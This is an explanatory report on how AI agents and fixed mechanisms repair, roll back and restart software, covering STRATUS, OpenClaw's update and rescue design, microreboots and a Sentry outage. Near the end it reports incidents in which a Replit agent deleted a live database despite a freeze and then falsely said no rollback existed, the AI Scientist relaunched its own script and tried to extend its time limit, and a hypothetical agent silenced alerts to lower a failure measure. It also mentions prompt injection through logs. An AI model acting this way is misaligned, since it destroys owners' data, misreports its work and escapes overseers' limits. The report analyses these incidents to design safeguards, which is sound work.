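How long to monitor a system after a repair depends on how long the failure took to develop. In Microsoft's example of a web service that ran short of memory, memory use had been climbing for two hours before the alert. A check five minutes after the repair would have passed whether or not the repair worked, so a useful check would have to last longer than two hours, under similar load.

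Engineers can also decide what to watch before they release a change. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, describes how the finance company Ramp does this for its spreadsheet product. Whenever engineers merge a change, a language model reads it and writes monitors for the changed code, with explicit limits on errors and delays. If a monitor fires, it sends the details to an agent for investigation. Such monitors suit repairs because they cover the code where new damage is most likely. But Cao and colleagues found that agents often miss failures when they write checks on their own programs, so it is safer to keep a separate measure of the result customers care about.

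### What can be undone

When a check fails, the owner wants the old state back. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* cites a study in which researchers searched 16,586 reports of problems with coding agents and confirmed 547 safety failures, rating 326 of them high or critical. More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup. Damage during repairs is therefore common enough to plan for, though the figure doesn't show that repair is unusually dangerous, because bug fixing and setup may also be the jobs people most often give such agents.

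The simplest way to undo a repair is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the state from before the change. For a settings file, this takes few resources and works nearly perfectly. It is much less suitable for a busy database, because restoring the snapshot discards every order and message that arrived after the agent made the copy. A snapshot also helps only if it includes everything the repair changed. If a repair edits a settings file and converts the database to a new format, restoring the file alone could leave a program that can't read its own data.

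A compensating action is a new step that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. Unlike restoring a snapshot, it leaves later work alone. But somebody has to know exactly what happened, and the old state is only roughly restored, since a refunded customer still sees two entries on the statement.

*SAFEFLOW* (2025) proposes tracking what to undo with a method borrowed from databases. The software logs every action with an identifier, a time, a source, a destination and whether it finished. If an agent crashes halfway through a repair, the log shows which changes were left unfinished, and these may need a different remedy from finished ones. The software also maps which steps depend on which. If one fails, it can notify the steps that relied on it and roll back or replan only that part of the work. For example, if an agent moves the Gateway to a new port and updates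 two other programs to match, undoing only the move would cut both programs off.

Restoring the old code cannot undo some effects. Antimetal's glossary for operations engineers lists sent emails, processed payments, messages delivered to outside systems and deleted data. In Sentry's checkout example, frustrated shoppers click "Pay" repeatedly and generate duplicate charge attempts. If any of the duplicates went through, restoring the index would fix the delay but would not refund the shoppers.

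Engineers can sometimes turn an irreversible step into a reversible one by delaying it. An agent that needs disk space could move old logs to a holding area that empties after a week. It could draft an email to customers and wait to send it until the repair has passed its checks. If a step can't be delayed, the agent has to check it before acting, and any remaining doubt is a good reason to ask a person.

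### The no-regression rule

*STRATUS*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, presents an agent system built around undoing changes. The system repairs cloud services with specialised agents that detect, diagnose and deal with failures, and a fixed sequence of states determines which agent acts when. Chen and colleagues formalise a safety rule they call transactional no-regression. A transaction, as in databases, is a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all.

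One can write the rule as follows. Let *s* be the state of the system before a group of changes, *s′* the state after it, and *μ* a number that measures how badly the system is failing, for instance by counting active alerts and failed requests. The agent may keep its changes only if

*μ*(*s′*) ≤ *μ*(*s*).

Otherwise it must undo all of them and return the system to *s*. Suppose the agent starts at *s*₀ and makes several attempts, which end in states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Each attempt either leaves *μ* no higher than before or restores the earlier state, so *μ*(*s*ₖ) ≤ *μ*(*s*₀) after every attempt *k*. As measured by *μ*, the agent leaves the system no worse than it found it, however many attempts fail.

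The rule also makes repeated attempts more useful. An agent that undoes its failures always starts again from the original problem, whereas the scripts in MicroRemed could add new mistakes to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair tasks from two collections of cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. They report that the rule itself improves repair, but the factor of 1.5 compares whole systems, so it doesn't measure the rule's contribution.

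The guarantee depends on several conditions that are hard to meet. The undo has to restore the old state completely, which rules out repairs that send emails, make payments or delete data. Nobody else can change the same parts of the system before the undo, or it could erase their work. *SAFEFLOW* addresses this by letting only one agent at a time lock a shared resource, but the lock doesn't stop a person who bypasses the software.

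The rule also permits harm while a group of changes is under way. If an agent shuts down a database in the second of ten steps and restores it later, customers will still have had an outage. Smaller groups shorten the period in which such harm can occur, but they can also block a repair that must briefly make things worse, such as one that needs a restart, if the agent measures *μ* too early.

The test's usefulness also depends heavily on what *μ* counts. If it counts only alerts, an agent could lower it by turning the alerts off. If it counts failed requests, Sentry's longer time limit would lower it, and so would a repair that switched off the login check. A measure that covers security, lost data and customers' waiting time would be better, but somebody has to write it before the failure and make sure the agent can't change it.

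### An agent that reverts its own repairs

A small system can apply much of this with ordinary tools. In *My pipeline inspector got hands*, Seifert (2026) describes an agent he built to look after data pipelines, the scheduled jobs that copy data between systems. The agent runs on Snowflake, a cloud data service, and at first it only read the logs of failed jobs and posted a diagnosis to Microsoft Teams. Seifert let it make repairs once he had checked that its diagnoses were good.

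When a job fails, the agent reads the log, the runs before and after, and the job's source code, then classifies the failure. If the cause looks temporary, the agent may rerun the job once. If the fault is in the code or the settings, it may call the `Apply_Fix` operation, which edits the files on the project's main branch, deploys them, reruns the job and reverses everything if that run fails. For other classes, such as bad data from the source, the agent makes no automatic change.

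The agent can't edit files freely. For each edit it supplies the exact text to replace and the replacement, and the old text has to occur exactly once. An edit based on an outdated reading of the file is therefore likely to fail before it does any harm. `Apply_Fix` also refuses to act in these cases:

- The run did not actually fail.
- The agent has already tried to repair that run.
- One of the agent's own attempts started the run.
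- The job has had three attempts in the past 24 hours.

These limits stop the agent from repairing its own repairs all night, and they probably prevent few successful repairs. Hu and colleagues found that when an agent doesn't find a promising approach early, more steps usually add much cost and little benefit. Seifert also requires the agent to declare high confidence in its diagnosis, but this condition is weaker because a model that is confidently wrong will meet it.

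Every attempt gets a row in a table, and "rollback_failed" is one of the possible results. This result is useful because a failed reversal leaves the job in a state that matches neither the old code nor the new code, and a person needs to know at once. Seifert also added switches in a second table that can disable each kind of action. An action with no entry in that table stays enabled. A more cautious owner could reverse this default, so that an empty or damaged table would stop all repairs.

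In terms of the no-regression rule, *μ* has only two values here, because a run either fails or succeeds. Seifert's version is stricter than the rule, because the agent keeps a change only if the run succeeds. But success means only that the job finished. Suppose a supplier renames a column and the agent gets the job running by leaving that column out. The run succeeds, the change stays, and the next day's reports lack that column's data. Reversing the code change alone also doesn't remove rows that a failed run had already copied. This hardly matters for a pipeline that replaces its whole table each time, but one that adds to a table would also need a compensating action.

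### Stopping at a draft

At many companies, the agent finishes with a pull request, a proposed code change that takes effect only after a person accepts it. Sentry's agent opens a draft pull request about six minutes after it starts. Snowflake, whose service Seifert's agent runs on, uses an agent on its own internal pipelines. That agent takes under 16 minutes on average to go from a failure to a proposal, according to Snowflake's *The Path to Autonomous Data Engineering* (2026). Block's engineers likewise decide what reaches Moneybot's customers.

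*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into four levels by how much they do without approval. An agent that drafts a repair and waits for approval would be at the second-highest level, and Seifert's would be at the highest. The levels describe authority, not ability, so the same model could run both agents. Shahriar and colleagues find that cybersecurity agents built for defence often need human approval, while those built for attack are more autonomous. One likely reason is that a defender's mistakes damage the defender's own systems.

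The main argument for having agents draft patches for human review is that tests can't catch every bad patch. A reviewer can notice that a patch deletes a feature or lengthens a time limit, even when every test passes. A wrong draft takes a few minutes to review, and nothing needs undoing if nobody accepts it. Sentry warns readers against building a system that fixes, deploys and monitors its own patches without people.

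Sentry says the share of its proposed repairs that people merged rose from 41% to 46% in six months. Some of the unmerged repairs may have been correct but unnecessary, and some of the merged ones may have been wrong, so the merge rate is a poor measure of correctness. But it suggests that applying every proposal automatically would have put many unwanted changes into live systems. Snowflake reports hundreds of merged proposals but not how many its engineers rejected. All these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

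The main drawback of drafts, as with any approval, is the wait. LangChain describes a system that always works on a new version while the broken one stays live. Review also gets less reliable as an agent writes more proposals, because the reviewer has less time for each.

An owner can often avoid waiting by separating recovery from repair. Antimetal recommends restoring the earlier version first and writing the fix once the situation is calm, because people who write code during an incident are more likely to introduce a second fault. Restoring an earlier version requires no new code and no understanding of the cause. The agent can then draft its repair for a person to read in the morning.

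Restoring the old version doesn't work when that version is broken too. If a supplier changes the format of its data, every earlier version of the pipeline fails in the same way, and only new code will get the job running before people arrive at work. Seifert's arrangement makes the most sense here, because a data job can usually run again without harm, the result arrives within one run, and few people see the data before morning. An agent that repairs a payment service has none of these advantages, since a wrong change may charge real customers before any check has finished.

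## Recovery actions fixed in advance

Restoring an earlier version needs no new code, so people can write and test that step long before anything breaks. The same is true of a restart. A step of this kind is a fixed recovery action if it has four properties:

- People decided what it does before the failure.
- They tested it under conditions close to those of a real failure.
- It makes a limited number of attempts, and then something else happens, such as a call to a person.
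- It runs without a language model, from the decision to start it to the check that it worked.

An action that a model chooses to trigger lacks the last property, even if people wrote and tested all of its code. When Azure SRE Agent proposes `restart_service`, Microsoft's engineers have already decided how the restart works, but the model picks the service and judges whether a restart suits the failure. The model can pick the wrong service, and nothing restarts if the model is unreachable. The service manager that restarts OpenClaw's Gateway avoids both problems, but it can't judge whether a restart will help. In the invented port failure, it could only keep starting a Gateway that rejects its settings file.

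### Why restarts cure so many failures

A restart often works even when nobody knows what caused the failure. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) gives several reasons. Bugs that survive testing mostly depend on unusual timing, the surrounding system or resources that slowly run out. A restart returns the program to its starting state, which is often the state its developers understand and have tested best. It also frees memory and connections that the program failed to release, and works even if the program no longer responds. The paper cites an estimate that up to 80% of the bugs that appear in live systems have no fix available at the time, so operators often have nothing better to try.

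A restart also discards the program's temporary data, which may be the problem. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* contrasts restarting with an older method that saved copies of a running program's state and restored one after a failure. That method rescued relatively few applications, probably in part because a saved copy can contain the same corruption that caused the failure.

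Restarting a component discards the data it holds, which is safe only if none of that data matters. Candea and colleagues therefore rebuilt an auction site modelled on eBay so that it kept all important data outside its components, in a database and a separate store for users' sessions. They could then perform what they called a microreboot, restarting one component, such as the one that lists categories of goods, while the rest of the site kept running.

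With 500 simulated users on the site, restarting a component (a microreboot) took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and restarting the whole server process took 19 seconds. The researchers planted three faults, one every ten minutes, and compared the two methods. An average of 3,917 requests failed for each process restart, against 78 for each microreboot. Part of this gap arose because sessions in this test were stored inside the server process, so restarting it also lost every user's session.

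A simple program with no understanding of the faults ran the recovery. It kept a score for each component and raised it whenever a page using that component failed. When a score got high enough, the program restarted that component. If failures continued, it restarted the part that serves the web pages, then the whole application, then the server process and finally the operating system. It notified a person if none of these restarts helped or if it detected the same failures recurring. This program has all four properties of a fixed recovery action. The researchers tested it only on their own prototype.

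For 19 of the 26 kinds of fault the researchers planted, restarting components got the site running again or the fault cleared up by itself. The share among real failures may differ, because the researchers found no published survey of such faults and chose theirs on advice from people in industry. In four of the 19 cases, the site ran again but somebody still had to repair the database by hand. These faults put in a valid but wrong value, for example by swapping the identities of two users. Restarting the whole server process would not have helped either.

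Small restarts can also leave problems that a large one would clear. If a component locks part of the database through a connection that the server doesn't know about, and shares that connection with another component, restarting the first component leaves the lock in place. Restarting the whole process closes the connection, which releases the lock.

Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers and groups related containers into "pods", recently added a way to restart a whole pod without replacing it. Until then, resetting a whole pod meant deleting it and creating a new one, possibly on another machine. According to Google's *In-place pod restarts* (2026), restarting in place helped one tool for large computing jobs cut its recovery time from minutes to seconds. But Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* explains that such a restart skips the usual grace period and shutdown steps, so a program that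 saves its work only when it shuts down would lose it. The pod also keeps its stored files, so a bad settings file would remain after the restart.

### What fast recovery is worth

Engineers measure availability as the share of time that a system works. It depends on the mean time to failure (MTTF), which is how long the system runs between failures on average, and the mean time to recover (MTTR):

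availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes an hour to recover is available about 99.9% of the time and down for almost nine hours a year. Cutting recovery time to one minute raises availability to about 99.998% and reduces yearly downtime to almost nine minutes. With one-hour recoveries, the service would have to run for 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, between failures to get the same result. Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) make this case for more research into fast recovery in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*. All software fails at some point, and cutting recovery time by a factor of sixty may well be easier than extending the time between failures by the same factor.

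Repair can also give higher availability under the formula. Suppose the service leaks memory and fails again two hours after every restart. Each restart takes only a minute, but availability is 2 hours out of 2 hours and 1 minute, or about 99.2%. If an agent took an hour to remove the leak, and this restored the 1,000 hours between failures, availability would rise to 99.9%. A restart is therefore a good first response to a failure, but repair is better when the failure keeps returning.

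Operators who can't remove a memory leak can still choose when to restart. Candea and colleagues had a program restart components one by one when free memory fell below 35%, stopping once it was back above 80%. The program had no information about which components leaked, so it recorded how much memory each restart freed and next time began with the component that had freed the most. Over 30 minutes, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the program restarted the whole server process.

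### Restarting before repairing

Fixed actions and model-driven repair can work in sequence. In an invented comparison, a restart takes one minute and cures 60% of failures, while an agent takes 30 minutes to diagnose and repair any failure. An owner who always calls the agent waits 30 minutes. If the owner restarts first, 60% of failures end after 1 minute and the other 40% after 31, so the average is

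0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 31 = 13 minutes.

More generally, if a restart takes *r* minutes and cures a share *p* of failures, and a repair takes *m* minutes, restarting first takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*m* minutes on average, which is less than *m* whenever *p* is greater than *r*/*m*. Here *r*/*m* is 1/30, so restarting first saves time even if it cures only one failure in 25.

The calculation assumes that a restart does no harm, that the owner can tell straight away whether it worked, and that the repair takes no longer afterwards. But a restart can destroy evidence by erasing whatever the program held in memory. If the lost evidence doubled the repair to an hour, the average would be 25 minutes, only slightly better than 30. Saving the logs and a copy of the program's memory before the restart avoids most of this loss.

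When a restart disrupts few enough requests, it makes sense even before anyone is sure that something is wrong, so it pairs well with a sensitive monitor. At Candea and colleagues' auction site, 102 requests failed during the first second that the recovery program waited, while a microreboot caused 78 to fail. Restarting the server process caused about 50 times as many failures as a microreboot, so 98% of the program's alarms could be false, with 49 unnecessary microreboots for each useful one, before it did more damage than one correctly triggered restart of the process.

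*SPEAR* (Chebolu, Mallick and Rana, 2026) applies the same order to code. Its system looks for security holes in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The test programs it generates often fail to compile or run. A repair agent first tries fixed templates for mechanical faults such as a missing import or a wrong name. It calls a language model only if the templates fail and the test still matters. After a set number of attempts, typically five, the agent gives up and the system changes its plan. The system also changes its plan when the cause is outside the test, for instance when an analysis tool keeps crashing, because rewriting the test would not help.

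The repairs succeeded 94% of the time, and 64% of the fixes came from templates. This is encouraging for the many failures with mechanical causes. But Chebolu and colleagues chose the order mainly to reduce calls to the model, and they repaired test code, where a wrong attempt harms nobody. They also note that their success rate measures whether a test compiles and runs, so a repaired test may still check the wrong thing.

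### How many times to try

A restart that fails once may work the second time, but more restarts will not fix a program that crashes at every start. Constant restarts also use up the machine's capacity and fill the logs. Two widely used systems limit restarts in different ways.

Programs in Erlang, a programming language from the telecoms company Ericsson, consist of many small processes. Some of these, called supervisors, start the others and restart them when they crash. According to Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a supervisor by default allows one restart in five seconds. If another is needed in that time, it stops all the processes it supervises and then itself. The failure then passes to the supervisor above, which can restart more of the program. That supervisor either restarts the stopped one or stops too. The limits multiply across levels, so if two levels each allow ten restarts,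 a crashing process can restart 100 times before the top level stops. The Erlang manual suggests allowing at most about three restarts at the top.

Kubernetes slows restarts but does not stop them. In version 1.36, it restarts a container immediately after the first crash, then waits 10 seconds, 20, 40 and so on, up to five minutes. *KEP-4603*, a Kubernetes design proposal, says the delay keeps a misbehaving container from starving the program that manages all the containers on that machine. It also calls the present delays conservative because they are the same for every type of failure. Operators can lower the five-minute maximum, and an experimental option, off by default, starts the delay at one second and caps it at one minute.

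Neither default limits the total number of restarts. A Kubernetes container that crashes as soon as it starts will restart about 100 times in an eight-hour night. An Erlang process that crashes every ten seconds can restart nearly 3,000 times in the same period, because it never reaches the two restarts in five seconds that would make its supervisor stop restarting it. Kubernetes also resets its restart delay once a container has run for ten minutes without problems, so the delay never grows for a service that leaks memory and crashes every 15 minutes.

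Limits on the restart rate protect the machine, but the owner also needs a limit over a longer period to learn that restarting isn't fixing the problem. Seifert, for example, lets his pipeline agent try three times in 24 hours on any one job. Kubernetes counts restarts, and a monitoring program can raise an alarm when the daily count gets too high.

### OpenClaw's rescue mode

Some fixed actions run only when a person starts them. In OpenClaw's rescue mode, the owner of an assistant that has stopped working sends a message with `/openclaw` and an exact command. If the Gateway is running, ordinary code carries out the command through the Gateway's typed operations. Otherwise, it uses a minimal set of local repairs that don't depend on the normal assistant.

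Anyone who could use rescue mode could reconfigure the machine remotely, so OpenClaw accepts rescue commands only in direct messages from an owner whose identity is explicitly recorded. Anonymous channels and rules that admit any sender don't qualify. Changes still need the owner's approval. Rescue mode can't install plugins, because that would download new code, and it never displays passwords or keys. For each settings change, the log records the sender and a fingerprint of the settings before and after.

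A restart through rescue mode nearly has all four properties. The developers wrote the command beforehand, no model is involved, and every attempt requires a new message from the owner. Their automated test of rescue mode provides some evidence that the commands run, but not that they restore broken assistants. A command that changes a setting is less like a fixed action, because the owner chooses the new value during the failure.

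The example in OpenClaw's June manual illustrates how a command can be reported as successful without fixing the problem. The owner asks for the status and learns that the Gateway is unreachable and the settings are invalid. The owner then requests a restart, confirms the plan and gets the reply "Applied". But a Gateway with invalid settings does not start, so the restart would probably have changed nothing.

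Rescue mode also needs a messaging channel that still works. In the invented port failure, the Gateway never started, so a message from the owner probably wouldn't arrive. The owner would have to go to the machine and run `openclaw doctor`.

### The argument for leaving the model out

OpenClaw's developers keep models out of rescue mode because of the risk from a compromised assistant. A more general version of their argument runs as follows:

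1. An owner needs an emergency path most when the normal agent has failed.
2. The agent may have failed because of its model. Its key may have expired, the company that hosts it may have an outage, or text planted in a log may have misled it.
3. An emergency path that uses the same model is likely to fail in the same cases.
4. At least one path should therefore work without the model.

Ordinary code is simpler and easier to test as an emergency path than a second model from another company. A second model would help with an outage or an expired key. It would help much less with planted text, because it would read the same logs as the first. It also needs its own key and connection, which may break without anyone noticing until the emergency.

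However, removing the model from a recovery path makes that path independent of the agent only for failures caused by the model. Suppose an agent can't fix 20% of failures and a fixed path can't fix 10%. If the two are independent, neither can fix 2% of failures. If the agent can't fix any of the failures that the fixed path can't, the figure is 10%, the same as with the fixed path alone. OpenClaw is probably somewhere between these extremes, because its rescue mode and normal assistant share a machine, a messaging channel and much of their code.

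The argument also doesn't establish how well the fixed path works. Code without a model won't follow instructions in a log entry, but it will carry out a bad rule as reliably as a good one.

### The rule that removed every region

Sentry, the error-monitoring company, had an outage of this kind on 21 February 2026, which Dubey describes from the company's side in *Seer fixes Seer*. Seer is Sentry's repair agent, and it also summarises each new error for customers. In the EU it used a small Google model, which Google serves from data centres in several regions. Sentry had paid for reserved capacity in one region, `europe-west1`, and was using only about 12% of it. In the other regions it used whatever spare capacity Google had.

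A failed request to the model takes two to four seconds to return, and an interactive repair session makes 50 to 100 requests. To spare customers these delays, Sentry's engineers had written a rule that temporarily dropped any region after six failures within a short time, without involving a model in the decision.

That day Google had trouble with the model in several EU regions. The outage then unfolded in this order:

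1. Some requests to `europe-west1` timed out. Most still succeeded, but six failures came close enough together for the rule to drop the region.
2. All the traffic moved to the other regions, where Sentry had no reserved capacity.
3. Those regions refused requests because of the extra load, and the rule dropped them one after another.
4. Within minutes no region was left, and every further request failed at once.

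Between 80 and 90% of summary requests failed, and Sentry recorded more than 40,000 errors. Without the rule, Google's problem would have caused only minor disruption.

Sentry's engineers had foreseen this problem in the US, where an exception in the code kept the rule from ever dropping the reserved region. They bought reserved capacity in the EU after an earlier incident, but nobody added the same exception there. The fix took six lines of code, and the failure rate returned to normal within minutes.

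The rule also counted failures without taking into account how many requests had succeeded. If a region handles 600 requests in the period the rule covers, six failures are only 1% of them. Sentry's engineers had chosen the failure threshold months earlier, when the load was different, and they are now replacing it with a limit on the share of requests that fail.

Seer, a model-based agent, did much of the diagnosis. Within seconds it found that over 99% of the errors came from the EU and traced them to regions being dropped. It also confirmed that most requests to `europe-west1` were still succeeding. The engineers completed the diagnosis because they knew that this region held the reserved capacity and should never have been on the list. Seer thus helped people end an outage that an automatic rule, with no model involved, had created from a small problem.

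This counts against the idea that a recovery action is safe because no model runs it. It counts much less against the four properties, because Sentry's rule had only two of them. People had set its content beforehand, and it ran without a model. Nobody had tested the EU version under a failure like this one, and although the rule dropped each region only temporarily, it didn't limit how many it could drop at once. If it had restored every region when few were left, most requests to `europe-west1` would probably have succeeded, even with the exception missing.

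AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, a guide for teams that run agents, covers both gaps. It recommends cutting off a service when its error rate is too high, for instance when half of all requests in a 60-second period fail, and testing it again every 30 seconds. It also warns that mechanisms that work individually can fail when combined, and advises teams to deliberately cause failures every three months in a system that customers don't use. A drill in which one EU region failed intermittently under normal load could have exposed Sentry's missing exception before customers did.

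### An agent that was wrong about rollback

An agent can also do harm by giving bad advice about a recovery action that works. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the hosting company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to touch anything. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, which retells the case from Lemkin's posts, reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. He tried the rollback and got his data back.

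The rollback existed outside the agent, so the agent's mistake could not break it. But a less stubborn owner might have believed the agent and given up, or started to rebuild the data by hand. The opposite mistake would be worse. If an agent wrongly tells the owner that a rollback is available, the owner may approve a change that nobody can undo.

Vanlightly argues that the confusion that leads an agent to cause damage can also prevent it from repairing the damage. His other example concerns Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that a user asked to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded. It then moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. It found the old folder empty and concluded that the move had worked. When the user asked it to reverse everything, it looked for the files in the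 folder it believed it had made.

Both cases are more than a year old, and Vanlightly took them from the users' posts. Newer agents may make such mistakes less often, but an owner doesn't have to rely on that. Without asking the agent, the owner can get a dated list of backups from the system that stores them, and can restore one to a separate copy to check whether it works.

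## Who may restart the system, and into which code

An owner who has found a good backup still has to decide whether to start the system from it. Restart authority includes that choice, and people can mean several different things when they grant it:

- Restarting the same version stops a program and starts it again with the code and settings it had before.
- Restarting into a change starts it with different code or settings.
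- Stopping leaves the program off until somebody starts it.
- Refusing to stop means the program keeps running, or comes back, after somebody entitled to stop it has tried to.

The command `openclaw gateway restart` can clear a memory leak, but it can also apply edits made to the files since the last start, such as a new port number. An agent that may both edit files and restart the program can therefore deploy its own changes without separate permission to do so.

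Taking away the agent's restart permission doesn't fully control which code runs. According to OpenClaw's *How an update runs*, an owner can install a new version with the option `--no-restart`, and the running Gateway then keeps its old code until a restart. If the Gateway crashes in the meantime, the service manager will probably start the new code without anyone having decided to. It is safer for the supervisor to always start the program from a recorded version that the agent can't edit. The agent can then request restarts without changing which version runs, and switching to a new version requires a separate decision.

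Somebody also has to decide which settings a program starts with. OpenClaw's Gateway used to replace invalid settings with earlier ones automatically when it started. The developers removed this feature in May 2026, according to the release notes *npm openclaw 2026.5.3-beta.2*. Since then, somebody has had to run `openclaw doctor --fix`. In the hypothetical port failure, the old behaviour would probably have kept the assistant answering. But it would also have undone the owner's latest edit, which in another case might have been a stricter access rule.

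### A script that relaunched itself

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system in which language models plan machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *The AI Scientist* that in one run the model added a command that made the experiment's script keep relaunching itself, and the processes multiplied until people stepped in. In other runs an experiment exceeded its time limit, and the model tried to lengthen the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster.

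One bad command was enough to cause this, even without a model that was trying to stay on, because the first version had little around it to contain the code it ran. The researchers recommended running the system in a container, with restricted internet access and a limit on storage. The 2025 instructions for the second version still list unintended processes among the risks and tell users to run it in a sandbox. These measures restrict the system's surroundings, but the model can still write the same command. A container keeps the copies away from the rest of the machine, but a cap on the number of processes is needed to stop them from multiplying inside it. The time limit also has to be kept where the model can't edit it.

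### Four possible holders

Restart authority can belong to the agent, a supervisor outside it, a deployment system (software that checks new versions and puts them into service) or a person.

| Who decides | If the agent is wrong | If the agent is stuck | If the agent is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its bad change goes live | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| An outside supervisor | It restarts whatever is on the disk, including a bad edit | It restarts the agent only if it checks for progress | It starts the agent again |
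| A deployment system | Its checks may reject the change | The old version stays in service | The old version stays in service |
| A person | They can refuse, if they notice | They can restart it once they know | They can start it again once they know |

A supervisor that checks only whether a process exists can't detect a stuck agent. It can also restart a process that someone stopped on purpose. If a person ends the Gateway's process directly, the service manager will usually start it again, so they have to stop the service through the service manager.

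Most systems need to divide authority over restarts. A supervisor can restart the same version at any hour, a deployment system can decide whether a new version passes, and a person can stop everything. The agent can propose any of these actions, but if it also has the authority to carry them out, its failure removes the means of recovery.

In *Making OpenClaw Self-Aware*, the blogger lispmeister (2026) proposes designs for an OpenClaw assistant that patches its own source code. In one, the agent restarts itself after a merge, the step that adds a change to the main code. lispmeister warns that without a strong separation between ordinary tasks and self-modification, an attacker can use prompt injection to insert code and rules of their choice, and recommends a dedicated developer agent with its own workspace and sessions. This limits what the agent reads, but the agent can still restart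 itself. The most ambitious design also feeds recent errors and Gateway logs to the agent on a schedule, which would bring outsiders' text back into the context that the separation was meant to protect. For that design, lispmeister adds a step that requires a person's consent.

An agent that restarts the program it runs in also can't watch the result. When an agent inside the Gateway runs `openclaw update`, the command passes the job to a helper process outside the Gateway and exits. OpenClaw warns that stopping the Gateway can also end the agent's shell and any commands queued after the update, so a check of the new version might never run. The agent receives confirmation only that the helper has taken over, and the agent or its owner has to ask for the outcome later. If the Gateway can't find a safe way to hand over an update requested through its own controls, it returns a command for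 somebody to run from outside.

### Checking, switching and watching

Staged activation means checking a new version while the old one stays in service, switching to it, watching it, and going back if it fails. OpenClaw updates itself this way on installations where a service manager runs the Gateway:

1. The updater prepares the new version beside the old one, which keeps answering messages.
2. It checks the settings and plugins with the new version's own tools, and rehearses any conversion of data on copies of the databases. It then starts a trial Gateway on those copies, which has five minutes to report that it is ready.
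3. Only after these checks does it stop the old Gateway. It swaps the program files, converts the real data and starts the new version.
4. It checks that the new Gateway is running, holds its port, identifies itself as the expected version and has working plugins and messaging channels.
5. If a check fails, the updater restores the previous version and its settings where it safely can, and then checks that version too.

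The trial Gateway runs with its messaging channels and scheduled jobs turned off, because otherwise two Gateways might answer the same message or run the same job. This means a broken WhatsApp connection can't show up until after the switch.

None of these checks uses a language model, so an unavailable model can't block an update or a rollback, according to OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery*. But an update can probably also pass every check after breaking the assistant's connection to its model. The Gateway would pass as healthy, but the owner would get no useful replies. A test message after the update would catch this, but its failure shouldn't trigger a rollback by itself, because the company that hosts the model may be having an outage.

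Flatcar, a version of Linux for servers that run containers, keeps the previous version installed after an update and returns to it by default unless the new version is marked as successful. An update program marks the new version once it has run for about two minutes. If it never runs that long, the boot loader (the small program that starts the operating system) goes back to the old version. No part of the new version has to work for this to happen, so it is a good defence against an update that breaks everything, including whatever would have reported the failure.

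Two minutes of running is a weak test, though. A web server could fail on every request while the operating system runs long enough for the version to be marked as successful. Owners can tighten the test by making the update program depend on their important services, so that it can't mark the version as successful unless those services start, but a version with a slow memory leak would still pass.

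Rolling back can also start a loop. After a rollback, Flatcar's update program still tries to update, so the machine may reinstall the same bad version, reboot, fail and roll back again. Flatcar provides instructions for switching off automatic updates. OpenClaw's documentation gives similar advice to anyone who manually returns to an older version, since an automatic updater could reinstall the newer one. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* says the feature is off by default, so this can happen only if the owner has enabled it. A deployment system could avoid the loop without stopping other updates by recording which versions it had rejected and requiring a person's approval before trying one again.

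### What happens after a failed update

If the trial Gateway doesn't start, the updater discards the new version, and the owner's assistant keeps answering messages throughout. The old Gateway is the one version that has already worked on this machine, so stopping it to investigate would turn a failed update into an outage. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* release notes, the aim is to stop the update before a known problem becomes a broken restart.

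OpenClaw waits until the updater has finished its own recovery before offering to start a coding agent to investigate. If both worked at once, the agent might edit files that the updater was restoring.

The developers have changed the rule for starting this agent several times. In an early version of the triage command, OpenClaw asked the user which agent to start. Later, a failed update in a terminal started one immediately. The developers then added a confirmation prompt but treated no answer as a yes. In the current version, according to OpenClaw, the agent starts only if the user explicitly says yes, and no answer within 30 seconds counts as a no. Updates that run without a person at the terminal save a diagnosis file and never start an agent. The agent uses the owner's account and paid tokens, and may be able to change files without asking, so silence from an owner who has left the screen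 is not meaningful consent. The drawback is that an update that fails at night has to wait until morning for repair.

Sometimes the updater refuses an update because it can't safely stop the Gateway, for instance when the update is running inside the Gateway. OpenClaw's documentation says the diagnosis must then leave the refusal in place, without stopping the Gateway, retrying the update or bypassing the safety checks. Otherwise the refusal would have little effect, since the next program could do what the updater had just refused to do. The same reasoning applies to the owner's control screen, where the owner must press a button to request a diagnosis, and doing so doesn't retry the update.

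If an update installs the new program but some of the later work fails, the owner can run `openclaw update repair` to finish jobs such as making plugins match the new version. The command doesn't install another version, and it never restarts the Gateway. If the Gateway must be stopped for the repair, the owner has to stop it first. A repair that also restarted the Gateway would put its own changes into effect without a separate decision, and might interrupt a conversation. Without an automatic restart, the owner can read the result first, although a crash soon after the repair could put the changes into effect anyway.

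After a successful repair, the original update command still ends with an error code, and its record still lists a failure. This matters even when the owner's assistant works again, because other programs act on that code. Suppose a company updates one machine first and the other 50 only if that update succeeds. If an agent repaired the first machine by hand-editing a file and the update then reported success, the company would send the same faulty version to 50 machines that lack the edit. Recovery may also have restored the old version, in which case the requested update never took place.

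OpenClaw also doesn't treat an agent's claim that it fixed the problem as evidence. The triage command's built-in repair counts a failed update as resolved only if the records contain a completed update, the right version is installed, the settings pass their checks and the Gateway is ready.

### Repair inside the update

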